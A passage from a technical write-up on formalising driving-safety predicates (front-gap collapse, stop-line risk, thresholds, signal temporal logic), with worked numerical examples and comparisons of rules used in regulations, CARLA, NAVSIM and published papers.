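So the same car at the same moment satisfies the United Nations table and violates RSS. The RSS distance depends mostly on how hard the ego vehicle is assumed to brake. Reimann and colleagues assume 6 m/s², chosen so that the distance roughly matches a German rule of thumb of half the speedometer reading in metres. With their values, the example car needs 31.8 m. Yan, Cui and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle also brakes at its maximum. If both vehicles brake at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle responds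 within 0.5 s and does not accelerate beforehand, 16.5 m is enough. An RSS violation therefore means little without its parameters. It also does not show how likely the lead vehicle is to brake as hard as assumed, and most lead vehicles never do.

### When the lead vehicle brakes

If the lead vehicle brakes to a stop at 4 m/s² while the ego vehicle continues at 15 m/s, the gap after t seconds is 25 − 6t − 2t² metres until the lead vehicle stops at 2.25 s. The cars collide at 2.34 s.

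| Time | Front gap | Time gap | Time to collision | Required deceleration, lead speed constant | Required deceleration, lead braking to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m | 1.67 s | 4.2 s | 0.7 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 21.5 m | 1.43 s | 2.7 s | 1.5 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |
| 1 s | 17 m | 1.13 s | 1.7 s | 2.9 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 11.5 m | 0.77 s | 1.0 s | 6.3 m/s² | 8.9 m/s² |
| 2 s | 5 m | 0.33 s | 0.4 s | 19.6 m/s² | 22.0 m/s² |

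The two versions of required deceleration disagree most when there is still time to act. After one second, the version that assumes the lead vehicle keeps a constant speed gives about half the value of the version that includes the lead vehicle's braking. The constant-speed version reaches the United Nations limit of 5 m/s² after 1.4 s, while the other reaches it after 0.8 s. By 1.4 s, stopping requires 7.7 m/s², which is close to the limit of a car on a dry road. The risk predicate of Chouai and colleagues uses the 5 m/s² limit but predicts motion at constant velocity, so it would tend to flag the risk closer to 1.4 s.

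### Defining a collapse

The column of time gaps in the table shows a front-gap collapse: an acceptable gap is almost gone two seconds later. To make this a predicate, a program needs values for "acceptable", "gone" and "quickly". With illustrative values, front-gap collapse is true at a given moment if

- the time gap is below 0.5 s;
- the time gap was above 1.5 s at some point in the previous 2 s;
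- the ego vehicle is faster than the lead vehicle.

In the example, the time gap falls below 1.5 s after 0.37 s and below 0.5 s after 1.82 s, so the predicate becomes true at 1.82 s. If the driver instead brakes at 5 m/s² from 0.5 s onwards, the time gap never drops below 1.4 s, the predicate stays false, and the ego vehicle stops 5 m short of the lead vehicle. The predicate thus identifies cases in which the gap shrinks and the driver does too little about it.

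However, the definition is better for finding collapses in a log than for warning of them. In the example, it becomes true only half a second before the collision, when stopping would take 14 m/s², more than a car's brakes can provide. Replacing the first condition with a required deceleration of at least 5 m/s², computed with the lead vehicle braking to a stop, makes the predicate true 1.5 s before the collision, but it then depends on the lead vehicle's estimated acceleration.

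The 2-second window also excludes slower approaches. At a constant ego speed, the time gap can fall by a full second within 2 s only if the average closing speed is at least half the ego speed, which is 7.5 m/s for an ego speed of 15 m/s and 15 m/s for 30 m/s. If the lead vehicle in the example held its 9 m/s, the fall from 1.5 s to 0.5 s would take 2.5 s, and the predicate would stay false right up to the collision. A longer window would catch this case but would also include more gradual closings that drivers manage without difficulty.

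Reimann and colleagues use a similar pattern with RSS in place of the time gap. In their formulas, danger is an RSS violation that lasts for a set time, and a scenario counts only if the vehicles first kept a safe distance for a set time. In early trials without the initial safe period, most of the formulas were trivially true for recordings that began with the vehicles already too close. In drone recordings of German highways, 99,656 pairs of vehicles violated the RSS distance at some point, far more than the number of collisions one would expect on those stretches of road. After requiring a safe distance for 0.6 s beforehand, they could match over 96% of the remaining cases to a scenario in an extended version of the international standard ISO 34502.

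The standard equates deceleration with a difference in speed, so on a strict reading, a lead vehicle that is braking but still faster than the ego vehicle does not count as decelerating. Reimann and colleagues therefore added negative acceleration as an alternative condition. The third condition of the collapse predicate has the same weakness in principle, but once the lead vehicle's braking has reduced the time gap to below 0.5 s, the lead vehicle is almost always the slower of the two.

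### Tailgating and planned braking

A car that follows another at 15 m/s with a steady gap of 6 m has a time gap of 0.4 s. This breaks the United Nations rule and the RSS rule, but the time to collision is undefined and the required deceleration is zero. As intended, the collapse predicate is false, because the time gap was never above 1.5 s and so did not collapse.

If the vehicle in front of a tailgater braked at 4 m/s², the 6 m gap would be gone in 1.7 s, and the collapse predicate would remain false throughout. Requiring an initial safe period, as Reimann and colleagues do, excludes the same cases. Del Re and colleagues created this situation with nine people in a driving simulator, which followed a car at 80 km/h with a target gap of 5 or 10 m until the lead car braked at 3, 4.5 or 6 m/s². The time gaps were already 0.23 and 0.45 s before the braking, so none of the trials could count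 as a collapse, although some were set up to end in a collision unless the person braked. These cases need a separate tailgating predicate, such as a time gap below 0.5 s for several seconds.

Planned braking can look like a collapse to a program that checks only distance. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary queue at 15 m/s and starts to brake at a gentle 2 m/s² when it is 60 m away. It stops 3.75 m behind the last car. The gap shrinks by more than half in under three seconds, but the time gap never falls below 1.9 s. Required deceleration separates the two cases more clearly. During the planned stop, it falls from 1.9 m/s² to 1.25 m/s² by the time the car has slowed to 5 m/s. In the braking example, it rises continuously because the ego vehicle does not respond. Time to collision is less helpful here. It equals the time gap because the queue is stationary, so it also drops to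 1.9 s, low enough to trigger a warning set at 2 s.

### Cut-ins, revealed vehicles and acceleration

Annex 3 of the United Nations regulation lists three critical scenarios for an automated vehicle: another vehicle merges in front of it, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, and the vehicle ahead suddenly decelerates. The ego vehicle can also make the gap collapse by accelerating.

In a cut-in, the lead vehicle changes from one record to the next. Suppose a car at 12 m/s moves in 7 m ahead of the ego vehicle in the example. The time gap drops from 1.67 to 0.47 s, and the collapse predicate immediately becomes true. The required deceleration falls slightly, from 0.72 to 0.64 m/s², because the new lead vehicle is faster than the old one. But the ego vehicle would now have to brake harder if the vehicle ahead braked to a stop at 4 m/s². It would need 4.5 m/s² behind the new lead vehicle, compared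 with 3.2 m/s² behind the old one.

The regulation allows for such jumps. After a cut-in, the system must restore its minimum distance at the next opportunity without harsh braking. It must avoid a collision with the newcomer if the time to collision exceeds

(v − vₗ)/(2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

when the newcomer's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane line. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² would just prevent contact, and the second allows for a delay. The duty applies only if the newcomer holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before that point. For the car that cuts in 7 m ahead, the limit is 0.6 s and the time to collision is 2.3 s, so the system would have to avoid the collision.

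Cut-ins can also produce false closing speeds. If a cut-in shortens the gap by 18 m in a tenth of a second, a program that estimates closing speed from the change in the gap would get 180 m/s. The program should instead calculate closing speed from the two vehicles' recorded speeds. It should also store the lead vehicle's identity with each measurement, so that an analyst can distinguish cut-ins from collapses in the gap to the same vehicle.

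When the lead vehicle leaves the lane, the time gap can grow even as the danger increases. Suppose the example's lead vehicle swerves and reveals a stationary car 45 m ahead of the ego vehicle. The time gap rises from 1.67 to 3.0 s, but the required deceleration also rises, from 0.7 to 2.5 m/s². If the ego vehicle does not brake, the collapse predicate becomes true only half a second before the collision. A program can find the danger earlier by computing required deceleration for every vehicle on the path, not only the nearest, since the state includes the stationary car even while the lead vehicle hides it. Reimann and colleagues wrote a formula for this three-vehicle case but did not test it because their software could handle only two vehicles.

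Accelerating reduces the ego vehicle's time gap because it shortens the distance to the lead vehicle and raises the ego vehicle's speed. If the example car accelerates at 2 m/s² behind a lead vehicle at a steady 9 m/s, its time gap falls below 0.5 s after 1.95 s, and the predicate becomes true. By then, the car must brake at 5.2 m/s² to avoid a collision.

### Near standstill

The time gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the ego vehicle's speed, so it grows without limit as the ego vehicle comes to a stop. If a car stands half a metre behind another and the one in front rolls back at 0.5 m/s, the time to collision is one second but the time gap is infinite. The "follows" predicate of Chouai and colleagues would not help either, because it does not apply when a vehicle moves backwards along the path at more than 0.3 m/s.

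Slow traffic also produces false collapses. When a car creeps towards a stationary vehicle at 1 m/s, its time gap falls from 1.6 s to 0.4 s in 1.2 s, as the distance shrinks from 1.6 m to 0.4 m. This meets all three conditions for a collapse, but the car can still stop in the remaining 0.4 m by braking gently, at 1.25 m/s².

Below walking speed, distance is the better measure. For passenger cars, the United Nations text replaces the time gap with a fixed minimum of 2 m below 2 m/s. This matches its table, where the minimum time gap at 2 m/s is 1.0 s, or 2 m. Chouai and colleagues also switch to distance in slow traffic. They count a vehicle as queuing behind another if it moves at no more than 2 m/s, the vehicle ahead moves at no more than 4 m/s and the gap is at most 12 m. This queue predicate reached an F1 score of 0.99 on both of their datasets, higher than any of their other predicates.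 A collapse predicate can likewise apply only when the ego vehicle is faster than 2 m/s, which excludes the creeping car. A separate minimum distance covers the vehicle that rolls back.

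## Stop-line risk

A red light or a stop sign requires a car to stop at a fixed point, so the braking calculation is simpler than for a moving lead vehicle. Finding that point and deciding whether the car has to stop there is harder, because a program must identify the signal or sign that governs the car's movement, locate its stop line, measure the distance from the front bumper to the line, and read the state of any signal.

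### Finding the line and the required braking

A junction usually has several signals, and each car must obey the one for its own direction. Chouai and colleagues represent this with three relations. One connects a signal to the lane or path it controls, another gives its current colour, and the third marks it as relevant to a particular car. A signal is relevant while the car approaches the path that the signal controls, until the car begins to occupy that path.

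Some lanes have one light for traffic going straight and another for traffic turning right, so the program also needs the car's direction to choose between them. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, translates German intersection law into formulas that a program can check on recorded traffic. It selects the light by the car's turning direction. As with the choice of lead vehicle, the direction comes from the planned route or, in a log, from the path the car later took.

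If the stop line lies at s₀ along the path, the centre of the car at s and the car's length is L, the distance from the front bumper to the line is

d = s₀ − (s + L/2).

In the second version of the running example, there is no lead vehicle and the centre of the car is 42.4 m before the line, so the distance d from the front bumper to the line is 40 m. A program that measured from the centre would report 2.4 m of room when the bumper reached the line.

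The time to the line is d/v, here 40/15 = 2.7 s. The required deceleration is v²/(2d), the formula for a lead vehicle with the lead speed set to zero, which gives 225/80 = 2.8 m/s². If the driver or the driving program takes a time τ to respond, the car covers a distance vτ before it starts to brake, and the requirement rises to

v² / (2·(d − v·τ)).

The table gives the values for a car that approaches the stop line at 15 m/s. With a delay of 1 s, the car has only 25 m left for braking and must decelerate at 4.5 m/s².

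| Distance to the line | Time to the line | Required deceleration, braking now | Required deceleration, braking after 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 4.0 s | 1.9 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 52.5 m | 3.5 s | 2.1 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 45 m | 3.0 s | 2.5 m/s² | 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 2.7 s | 2.8 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 2.0 s | 3.75 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 1.3 s | 5.6 m/s² | 22.5 m/s² |

If the limit for stop-line risk is 4 m/s², the example car is at risk only if the delay is included. The delay belongs in the formula only until the car starts to brake. Suppose the car brakes at 2.8 m/s² from the 40 m point. After one second it is 26.4 m from the line, moving at 12.2 m/s, and still needs 2.8 m/s² to stop at the line. A program that kept adding the delay would report 5.2 m/s² and raise a false alarm.

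As with time to collision, two cars with the same time to the line can need very different braking. A car travelling at 5 m/s, 13.3 m from the line, is also 2.7 s away, but it needs braking of only 0.9 m/s² to stop there.

### Yellow lights and the dilemma zone

A driver facing a yellow light may not have to stop. In 1960 Gazis, Herman and Maradudin analysed the choice between stopping and going in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*. A driver needs a minimum distance from the stop line to stop comfortably, and must be within a maximum distance to get through before red. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, the road between the two is a dilemma zone, where a driver can neither stop comfortably nor get through before red.

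With a 3 s yellow, a 1 s delay and comfortable braking of 3 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 15 m for the delay and 225/6 = 37.5 m for the braking, or 52.5 m in all. At constant speed it covers 45 m during the yellow, so a car between 45 and 52.5 m from the line when the light turns yellow is in the dilemma zone. The example car, at 40 m, is closer than that and reaches the line a third of a second before red if it holds its speed.

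The zone grows with speed because braking distance increases with the square of speed. There is no zone at 10 m/s, but at 20 m/s it extends from 60 to 86.7 m. Gazis and colleagues also considered the time a car needs to clear the junction. If the junction is 15 m wide and the whole car must clear it before red, the example car must travel another 19.8 m, which moves the lower end of the zone from 45 to 25.2 m.

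A yellow of at least τ + v/(2b), where b is the comfortable deceleration, eliminates the dilemma zone for cars that only have to reach the stop line before red. At 15 m/s this is 3.5 s. In Philadelphia, lengthening the yellow by about a second reduced red-light violations by 36%, according to *Red light running*, a page by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. This fits the theory, but it does not show how many of the avoided violations began in a dilemma zone.

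Drivers in the dilemma zone are physically able to stop, but the braking is uncomfortable. At 15 m/s, a driver in the zone who responds within a second can stop by braking at 3.0 to 3.75 m/s². A stop-line predicate would flag all of these cars with a limit of 3 m/s² and none with a limit of 4 m/s².

Whether a car has to stop on yellow also depends on the law. Under the German rule as Maierhofer and colleagues formalise it, a car must wait at a yellow light if it can stop without braking harder than 4 m/s². The example car needs to brake at only 2.8 m/s², so it must stop even though it could reach the line before red. *What is running a red light?*, a web page from Prince George's County, Maryland, describes only drivers who enter the intersection after the signal has turned red as violators. Crossing on yellow in the example could therefore be a violation in Germany but legal in Prince George's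 County.

As printed, the German formula forbids crossing on yellow only if the car has been able to stop at every moment since the light changed. A car that drives on loses this ability before it reaches the line, after 0.8 s in the example, so its crossing does not break the formula. A program can avoid this problem by checking once, when the light turns yellow, whether the car can stop, and storing the result.

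A recorded state includes the colour of the light but not the time left until red. A program analysing a log can look ahead to when the light turns red. A warning that runs during the drive has to assume how long the yellow lasts, unless the simulator supplies the duration.

### Risk and violation

A car can be at stop-line risk without committing a violation, which means crossing on red or passing a stop sign without the required stop. Suppose a car at 15 m/s approaches a red light and never brakes. With a deceleration limit of 4 m/s² and a delay of 1 s, the risk predicate becomes true 43 m from the line, 2.9 s before the crossing. Without the delay, it becomes true at 28 m, 1.9 s before. At 14 m the car needs to brake at 8 m/s², about the most it can achieve on a dry road, so the violation becomes unavoidable almost a second before it happens.

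Risk and violation can also occur separately, so a program should record both. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² and stops at the line was at risk but committed no violation. Rolling past a stop sign at 2 m/s is a violation with hardly any risk beforehand, because the required deceleration reaches 4 m/s² only in the last half metre.

### Violation rules in use

The current CARLA competition multiplies a route's score by 1/(1 + Σc·n), where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is the coefficient for that type, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Running one red light, with no other infractions, cuts the score to 71% of its original value. The published criteria do not define which part of the car has to cross the line for an infraction to count.

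The earlier rules in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied the score by 0.70 for each red light run and by 0.80 for each stop sign run. Because further violations could lower the score more than the extra distance raised it, a program could score better by stopping partway along the route. CARLA changed the formula to remove this incentive. Running five red lights would have left 17% of the score under the old formula and leaves 33% under the new one.

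NAVSIM's first version had no rule for traffic lights. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that they tried one, but it often flagged the human driver for violations that had not happened, because nuPlan fills in and adjusts its signal states after the drive. The second version includes a pass-or-fail traffic-light check that multiplies the total score, so one violation reduces the score to zero. Cao and colleagues also exempt a program from this check when the human driver failed it. This removes many false violations caused by wrongly red labels, but a program that runs a real red light still passes if the label is wrongly green.

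Papers describe the NAVSIM red-light check differently. *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes it as whether the car crosses a stop line at a red light, while *CodeWAM* (2026) refers to the red-light regions that the evaluator represents. The difference matters for a car that stops with its bumper 30 cm over the line, because it has crossed the line but may not have entered a region that begins at the junction.

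The check also does little to separate good programs from bad ones. Cao and colleagues list eleven programs, which scored 99.3 to 100 on the recorded starting positions and 97.6 to 99.2 on the invented ones. One of them ignores traffic lights and continues at constant velocity, yet it scored 99.3 and 98.0. The test follows each planned path for only four seconds, so a car at 15 m/s that starts more than 60 m from the line cannot fail by holding its speed. Cao and colleagues found that a reduced NAVSIM score correlates strongly with results from longer interactive simulation, but they had to omit the traffic-light check from that comparison because nuPlan's simulator does not support it.

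Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, uses the rule as a training signal. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) trains a driving program in CARLA whose input includes the colour of the light, the distance to its trigger region and a marker for a 20 m stop zone. The program receives a large penalty for crossing on red and rewards for stopping correctly and resuming on green. These rewards start in the third of five training stages, after the program has learned basic control.

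Saleem and Kim also penalise idling, except when a car waits at a red light within the stop zone. A car waiting 25 m back in a queue would therefore lose reward for behaving correctly, although this does not happen in their tests, which have no moving traffic. The zone is also too short to serve as a braking warning, because a car that enters it at 15 m/s needs to brake at 5.6 m/s² to stop at its far end.

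| Rule | What counts as a violation at a light | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, current competition | Running a red light | Score multiplied by 0.71 for one infraction |
| NAVSIM, second version | Planned path crosses on red within 4 s | Score of zero, unless the human driver did the same |
| Saleem and Kim | Crossing on red | Large negative reward |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | Crossing on red, or on yellow if the car could have stopped | Formula becomes false |

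### Stopping in the wrong place

A car that stops with its bumper just past the line at a red light has broken the rule, but it is much less dangerous than one that drives through. When Maierhofer and colleagues ran their traffic-light rule on simulated traffic, about 18% of the vehicles violated it, mostly because they stopped slightly too late. According to AllLaw's *Traffic Tickets for Running a Red Light*, an American legal guide, a driver can get a ticket for pulling too far forward before stopping. Recording the overshoot in metres and the speed at the line lets an analyst separate late stops from real red-light running.

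Once the bumper passes the stop line, the distance d is negative, so the formula for required deceleration gives a negative number, which is below any limit. A program that does not check the sign of d would classify a car that has just run the light as safe.

Maierhofer and colleagues treat a stop line as "in front" of a car only within 1 m, and detect a crossing when the line is in front at one time step and not at the next. At ten records a second, a car at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m between records, so it can go from 1.2 m before the line to 0.3 m past it without the line ever counting as in front. Their red-light rule would still catch this car, because it also forbids being in the junction. Their stop-sign rule has no such condition, so it could miss the fastest offenders. Checking whether the distance to the line changes sign between two records detects crossings at any speed.

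Some junctions have no painted stop line, and some maps omit the line where there is one. Where no line is painted, Prince George's County requires drivers to stop before the crosswalk and before entering the intersection. AllLaw's *Stop Sign Tickets* gives a similar order for stop signs. Drivers stop behind the line or the crosswalk, and where neither exists, they may approach the intersection. A program can look for the stopping point in the same order. The stop lines that Yan and colleagues reconstruct from lane starts may be several metres from the painted ones. If the true line is 40 m away and the program places it at 45 m, the required deceleration falls from 2.8 to 2.5 m/s², and a car that stops correctly appears to stop 5 m early.

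### Stop signs and turning on red

A stop sign requires a driver to halt and then give way, so checking compliance takes more than one predicate. For the halt, Maierhofer and colleagues require the car to stand within 1 m of the line for 3 s, at no more than 0.1 m/s. On drone recordings of two German junctions, about 90% of vehicles met the rule. This share is low given that most vehicles in the recordings never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule. Some drivers rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just after it. A driver who halts 1.5 m before the line and then drives on would also break the rule.

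A separate rule covers giving way. The car must not make a vehicle with priority brake at 1 m/s² or more, and it must not be in the area where their paths cross if the other vehicle will get there within a second. It must also wait half a second after the other vehicle has left that area. A driver who halts for 3 s and then pulls out in front of a bus satisfies the halting rule but breaks the give-way rule. The required deceleration at the line applies only to the halting rule.

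In Prince George's County, a driver may turn right on red after a complete stop, unless a sign prohibits it, and must yield to pedestrians and other traffic. German law allows the turn only at lights with a green arrow sign, again after a stop. A predicate that counts every crossing on red as a violation therefore flags legal right turns, and one that ignores right turns misses drivers who never stop. The formulas of Maierhofer and colleagues exempt right turns at a green arrow from the red-light rule and check only priority, so none of the five rules in their paper tests whether the driver stopped. It is better to treat a permitted right turn on red like a stop sign, which requires data on the turning direction, the local law and any sign at the junction.

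### Lights that change, lead vehicles and wrong links

The example car takes 0.32 s to cross a line at 15 m/s, so the light can turn red after the front has crossed but before the rear has. Prince George's County does not count it as a violation if a driver is already in the intersection when the light turns red, for example while waiting to turn left. A program that checks only whether the car overlaps a red region would flag this driver. The program should instead store the light's colour when the front bumper crosses the line.

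That moment usually falls between two records. NAVSIM's annotations are half a second apart, and the example car covers 7.5 m in that time, so the light's colour when the car crosses the line can be uncertain. According to IIHS, many red-light camera programmes allow drivers a short grace period after the light turns red. A predicate can also allow a grace period, at least as long as the interval between records.

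The gap to a lead vehicle can fail to show that a car needs to brake for the stop line. Suppose another car drives 25 m ahead of the example car at the same 15 m/s and passes the line just before red. The gap stays constant, so the required deceleration behind the lead vehicle is zero, but the example car still needs 2.8 m/s² to stop at the line. In a queue, the distance to the line understates the braking needed. If two cars are waiting at the line with 2 m between them, the rear bumper of the second is 28.4 m ahead, and the example car needs 4.0 m/s² to avoid it. Computing both requirements and keeping the larger covers both cases.

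Linking a signal to the wrong lane can produce a false violation. If a program assigns a red left-turn light to a car going straight on a green light, the required deceleration rises steeply as the car approaches, and the car then appears to run the light. If the lights are reversed, the program misses a real violation. The lights' positions could help expose a wrong link, but according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), NAVSIM's map annotations give only the lights' states, not their precise locations.

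Signal states can also be checked against traffic. If several cars in a row cross at speed on "red", the label or the link is probably wrong. Conflicting directions also do not get a green light together. Yan and colleagues list ten permitted combinations of green lights for a standard four-way junction, so a state that matches none of them must contain an error. Their method may work less well at junctions with five or more approaches or unusual layouts.

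### Violations that come from bad labels

Yan and colleagues counted a Waymo scene as a red-light violation if at least one vehicle crossed a stop line on red during the nine-second scene. Correcting the signal labels lowered the rate from 15.7% to 2.9%, removing roughly four in five apparent violations. Applied to the more than 360,000 scenes with signals, those rates correspond to about 57,000 and 10,000 scenes. The original labels were wrong mostly because the car's cameras capture only the lights that face its own approach and the software that reads them makes mistakes.

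The four-in-five figure is an estimate, because the correction favours signal states that vehicles obey. It treats speeds above 3.5 m/s or acceleration above 0.5 m/s² near the line as evidence of a green light. But the corrected figure also covers directions that had no signal state in the original data, where more violations could be found.

To measure accuracy directly, Yan and colleagues simulated a junction in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where they knew the lights' true colours. They hid 80% of the states for lights that did not face the recording car and corrupted 5% of the visible ones. The method recovered 96 to 98% of the states under three signal timings. But they chose its settings from 960 combinations using the same simulation, so accuracy on other junctions may be lower.

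The corrected labels are still unsuitable for studying the dilemma zone. Yan and colleagues infer only red and green, then relabel the last two seconds of every green as yellow. At 15 m/s, shortening the yellow from 3 s to 2 s moves the lower end of the zone from 45 to 30 m, so the example car at 40 m would appear to be in the zone when it may not have been.

Label errors also limit comparisons between simulated and real traffic. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports traffic-violation rates of 3.5% and 3.9% for two programs that generate traffic from Waymo scenes. These rates are far below the original 15.7% for real traffic but slightly above the corrected 2.9%. Neither comparison is exact, because Yan and colleagues count scenes in which any vehicle crosses on red, while Wang and colleagues use a benchmark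 that scores selected road users.

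## From a measurement to a yes or no

Turning a required deceleration of 5.6 m/s² into a yes or no takes a threshold. Thresholds usually come from regulation, the physical limits of braking, the spread of normal driving, or recorded conflicts and crashes, and these sources often give different values.

### Where thresholds come from

A regulation has the advantage that a public body chose and published the number, as with the United Nations criterion of 5 m/s². But laws often use words instead of numbers. German law, for example, allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. Courts later set the minimum speed difference for trucks at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues, who found no other figure, applied it to cars as well. They also point out that the law does not specify how hard a car can be expected to brake, which may depend on the road surface.

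Required deceleration has a direct physical limit, because a car on a dry road can brake at no more than about 8 m/s². Time to collision has no single physical limit, because a value of 1.5 s requires braking at 2 m/s² when the closing speed is 6 m/s and at 8 m/s² when it is 24 m/s. *HERMES* (2026), a method for predicting conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, combines limits of 1.5 and 3 s with distance limits based on an approximate stopping distance, which reduces false labels for road users who are far apart.

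Setting a threshold at a percentile requires no crash data, but the threshold flags the same share of driving whether the drivers are careful or reckless. The same percentile also gives a different threshold in seconds for each type of conflict. *Two-dimensional ETTC–labeled longitudinal and lateral conflicts for interpretable real-time crash risk prediction* sets severity thresholds from the cumulative frequencies of 5,243 lengthwise and 3,735 sideways conflicts near motorway exits. The sideways conflicts had shorter times to collision at every percentile.

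Thresholds fitted to recorded events depend on which events are in the data. *Traffic flow clustering framework using drone video trajectories* (2023) sorts traffic into conflicts and non-conflicts and uses the boundary between them as the threshold. This threshold was between 2.9 and 4.0 s, depending on the traffic state, compared with a preset value of 1.5 s. *Assessment of the stopping for right-turning large vehicles policy in Nanjing* clusters conflicts between turning trucks and pedestrians or cyclists. With two clusters, the reference value for a general conflict was 3.32 s in the control group and 1.34 s in the experimental group. The two groups' conflict counts would not be comparable if each group had its own threshold.

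A threshold also applies only to the formula it was set for. In *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025), a statistical method for rare extremes gives a threshold of 1.57 s for ordinary time to collision but 1.10 s for a version that includes changing acceleration.

### One moment, several verdicts

The lowest time-to-collision thresholds here come from *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), a benchmark of 300,000 driving scenarios that language models wrote for a simulator. It sets the limit for "unsafe" at 0.5 s and for a near miss at 1.0 s. Salah and colleagues describe 1.5 s as a common threshold. *FLUID* (2025), a set of vehicle paths at junctions, uses 2 s. *Addressing unobserved heterogeneity at road user level* (2022) uses 3 s for slight conflicts and 1.5 s for severe ones, and *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection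 Dynamics* (2025) uses 4 s.

One second into the braking example, the time to collision is 1.7 s, which is safe under the thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 s and unsafe under the other three. If the lead vehicle keeps braking to a stop, the car needs to brake at 5.6 m/s², above the 5 m/s² criterion. The collision happens at 2.34 s, and the table shows when the predicate would become true under each threshold.

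| Time to collision below | Used by | Becomes true after | Braking needed at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models* | 0.05 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 3 s | *Addressing unobserved heterogeneity*, slight conflicts | 0.37 s | 3.8 m/s² |
| 2 s | *FLUID* | 0.83 s | 5.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Common value | 1.12 s | 6.2 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | Ferrag and colleagues, near miss | 1.47 s | 8.6 m/s² |
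| 0.5 s | Ferrag and colleagues, unsafe | 1.87 s | 16.0 m/s² |

By the time the example counts as a near miss under the 1.0 s threshold, braking alone can no longer prevent the collision. This matters little for labelling a finished simulation, as Ferrag and colleagues do, but 1.0 s would be a poor threshold for a warning. The 2 s threshold nearly matches the 5 m/s² criterion in this example, but it would not at other speeds.

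The formula Ferrag and colleagues print also subtracts one vehicle's position from the other's without subtracting their lengths. If those positions are the centres, the example's time to collision after one second would be 2.2 s. At any closing speed under 9.6 m/s, two cars 4.8 m long would touch before the time to collision fell below 0.5 s. The separate collision check would detect the crash, but a near miss at such a speed could never count as unsafe.

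Changing the measure can affect the count even more than changing the threshold. Reimann and colleagues compared their results with an earlier analysis of the same German highway recordings, which found 144 dangerous cut-ins with a time to collision below 4 s and 7,219 with a time gap below 2 s. Using their own formula, based on the RSS distance, they found 9,364. A car that cuts in close but drives faster than the car behind has a short time gap but no time to collision, so it can count as dangerous by time gap but not by time to collision.

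### Rules over time

A single record beyond the threshold may be a measurement error, so many rules require the condition to last. Reimann and colleagues counted 32,398 pairs of cars in which danger arose after a safe start. When they required the danger to last at least 0.6 s, 28,881 remained.

Requiring a condition to hold for a minimum duration delays the warning. In the braking example, the car needs to brake at more than 5 m/s² from 0.84 s onwards. A rule that waits another 0.6 s becomes true at 1.44 s, when the car needs to brake at 8.3 m/s². A minimum duration is therefore better suited to analysing logs than to warning about sudden braking.

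When a measure hovers near its threshold, the predicate flickers between true and false. Suppose seven successive times to collision are 1.52, 1.49, 1.51, 1.48, 1.52, 1.47 and 1.53 s. With a single threshold at 1.5 s, a program counts three conflicts. If the predicate turns on below 1.5 s and off only above 2 s, the program counts one. Foretellix's lane checker also uses two thresholds, with a higher limit for starting an interval than for recording a return. The gap between the thresholds should be larger than the usual measurement error, but if it is too large, separate events merge.

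Total duration is also a useful measure in itself. *Microscopic risk assessment of highway weaving sections* records both the time each vehicle spends in conflict and its shortest time to collision, which distinguishes a brief dip from a long close approach.

The interval between records limits all these rules. In the example, the time to collision is below 0.5 s only for the last 0.47 s before impact. Data recorded every 0.1 s, the interval Ferrag and colleagues use, contain four or five records in that period. Data recorded every half second contain one or none, so a rule that requires two consecutive records can never be met. Rules should therefore give durations in seconds, with a check that the data have enough records to test them.

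### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a notation for writing such rules so that a program can evaluate them. It adds time operators to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). G[0,2] means "at every moment in the next two seconds" and F[0,2] means "at some moment in the next two seconds". *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses operators for the past, including O[0,2], "at some moment in the last two seconds".

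The three conditions below use c for the clearance to the lane line, h for the time gap, v and vₗ for the two speeds, and b for the braking needed to stop at the line. Each formula describes safe behaviour, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| No lane departure | G[0,2] (c > 0) |
| No front-gap collapse | G[0,2] ¬(h < 0.5 ∧ O[0,2] (h > 1.5) ∧ v > vₗ) |
| No stop-line risk | G[0,2] (¬must stop ∨ b < 4) |

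Robustness extends the margin of a single comparison to a whole formula. It is negative when the formula fails. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" and G take the smallest value, and "or" and F take the largest. So for a formula that starts with G, robustness is the worst margin in the window.

Take the collapse formula and the braking example, with records every half second. The time gaps are 1.67, 1.43, 1.13, 0.77 and 0.33 s. At two seconds, the three comparisons inside the brackets have these margins:

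- time gap below 0.5 s: 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17 s;
- time gap above 1.5 s at some point in the last two seconds: 1.67 − 1.5 = 0.17 s;
- ego vehicle faster than the lead vehicle: 15 − 1 = 14 m/s.

The smallest is 0.17, and applying "not" gives −0.17. The same steps give 1.17, 0.93, 0.63 and 0.27 for the earlier records. The smallest of the five values is −0.17, so the formula fails by 0.17 s.

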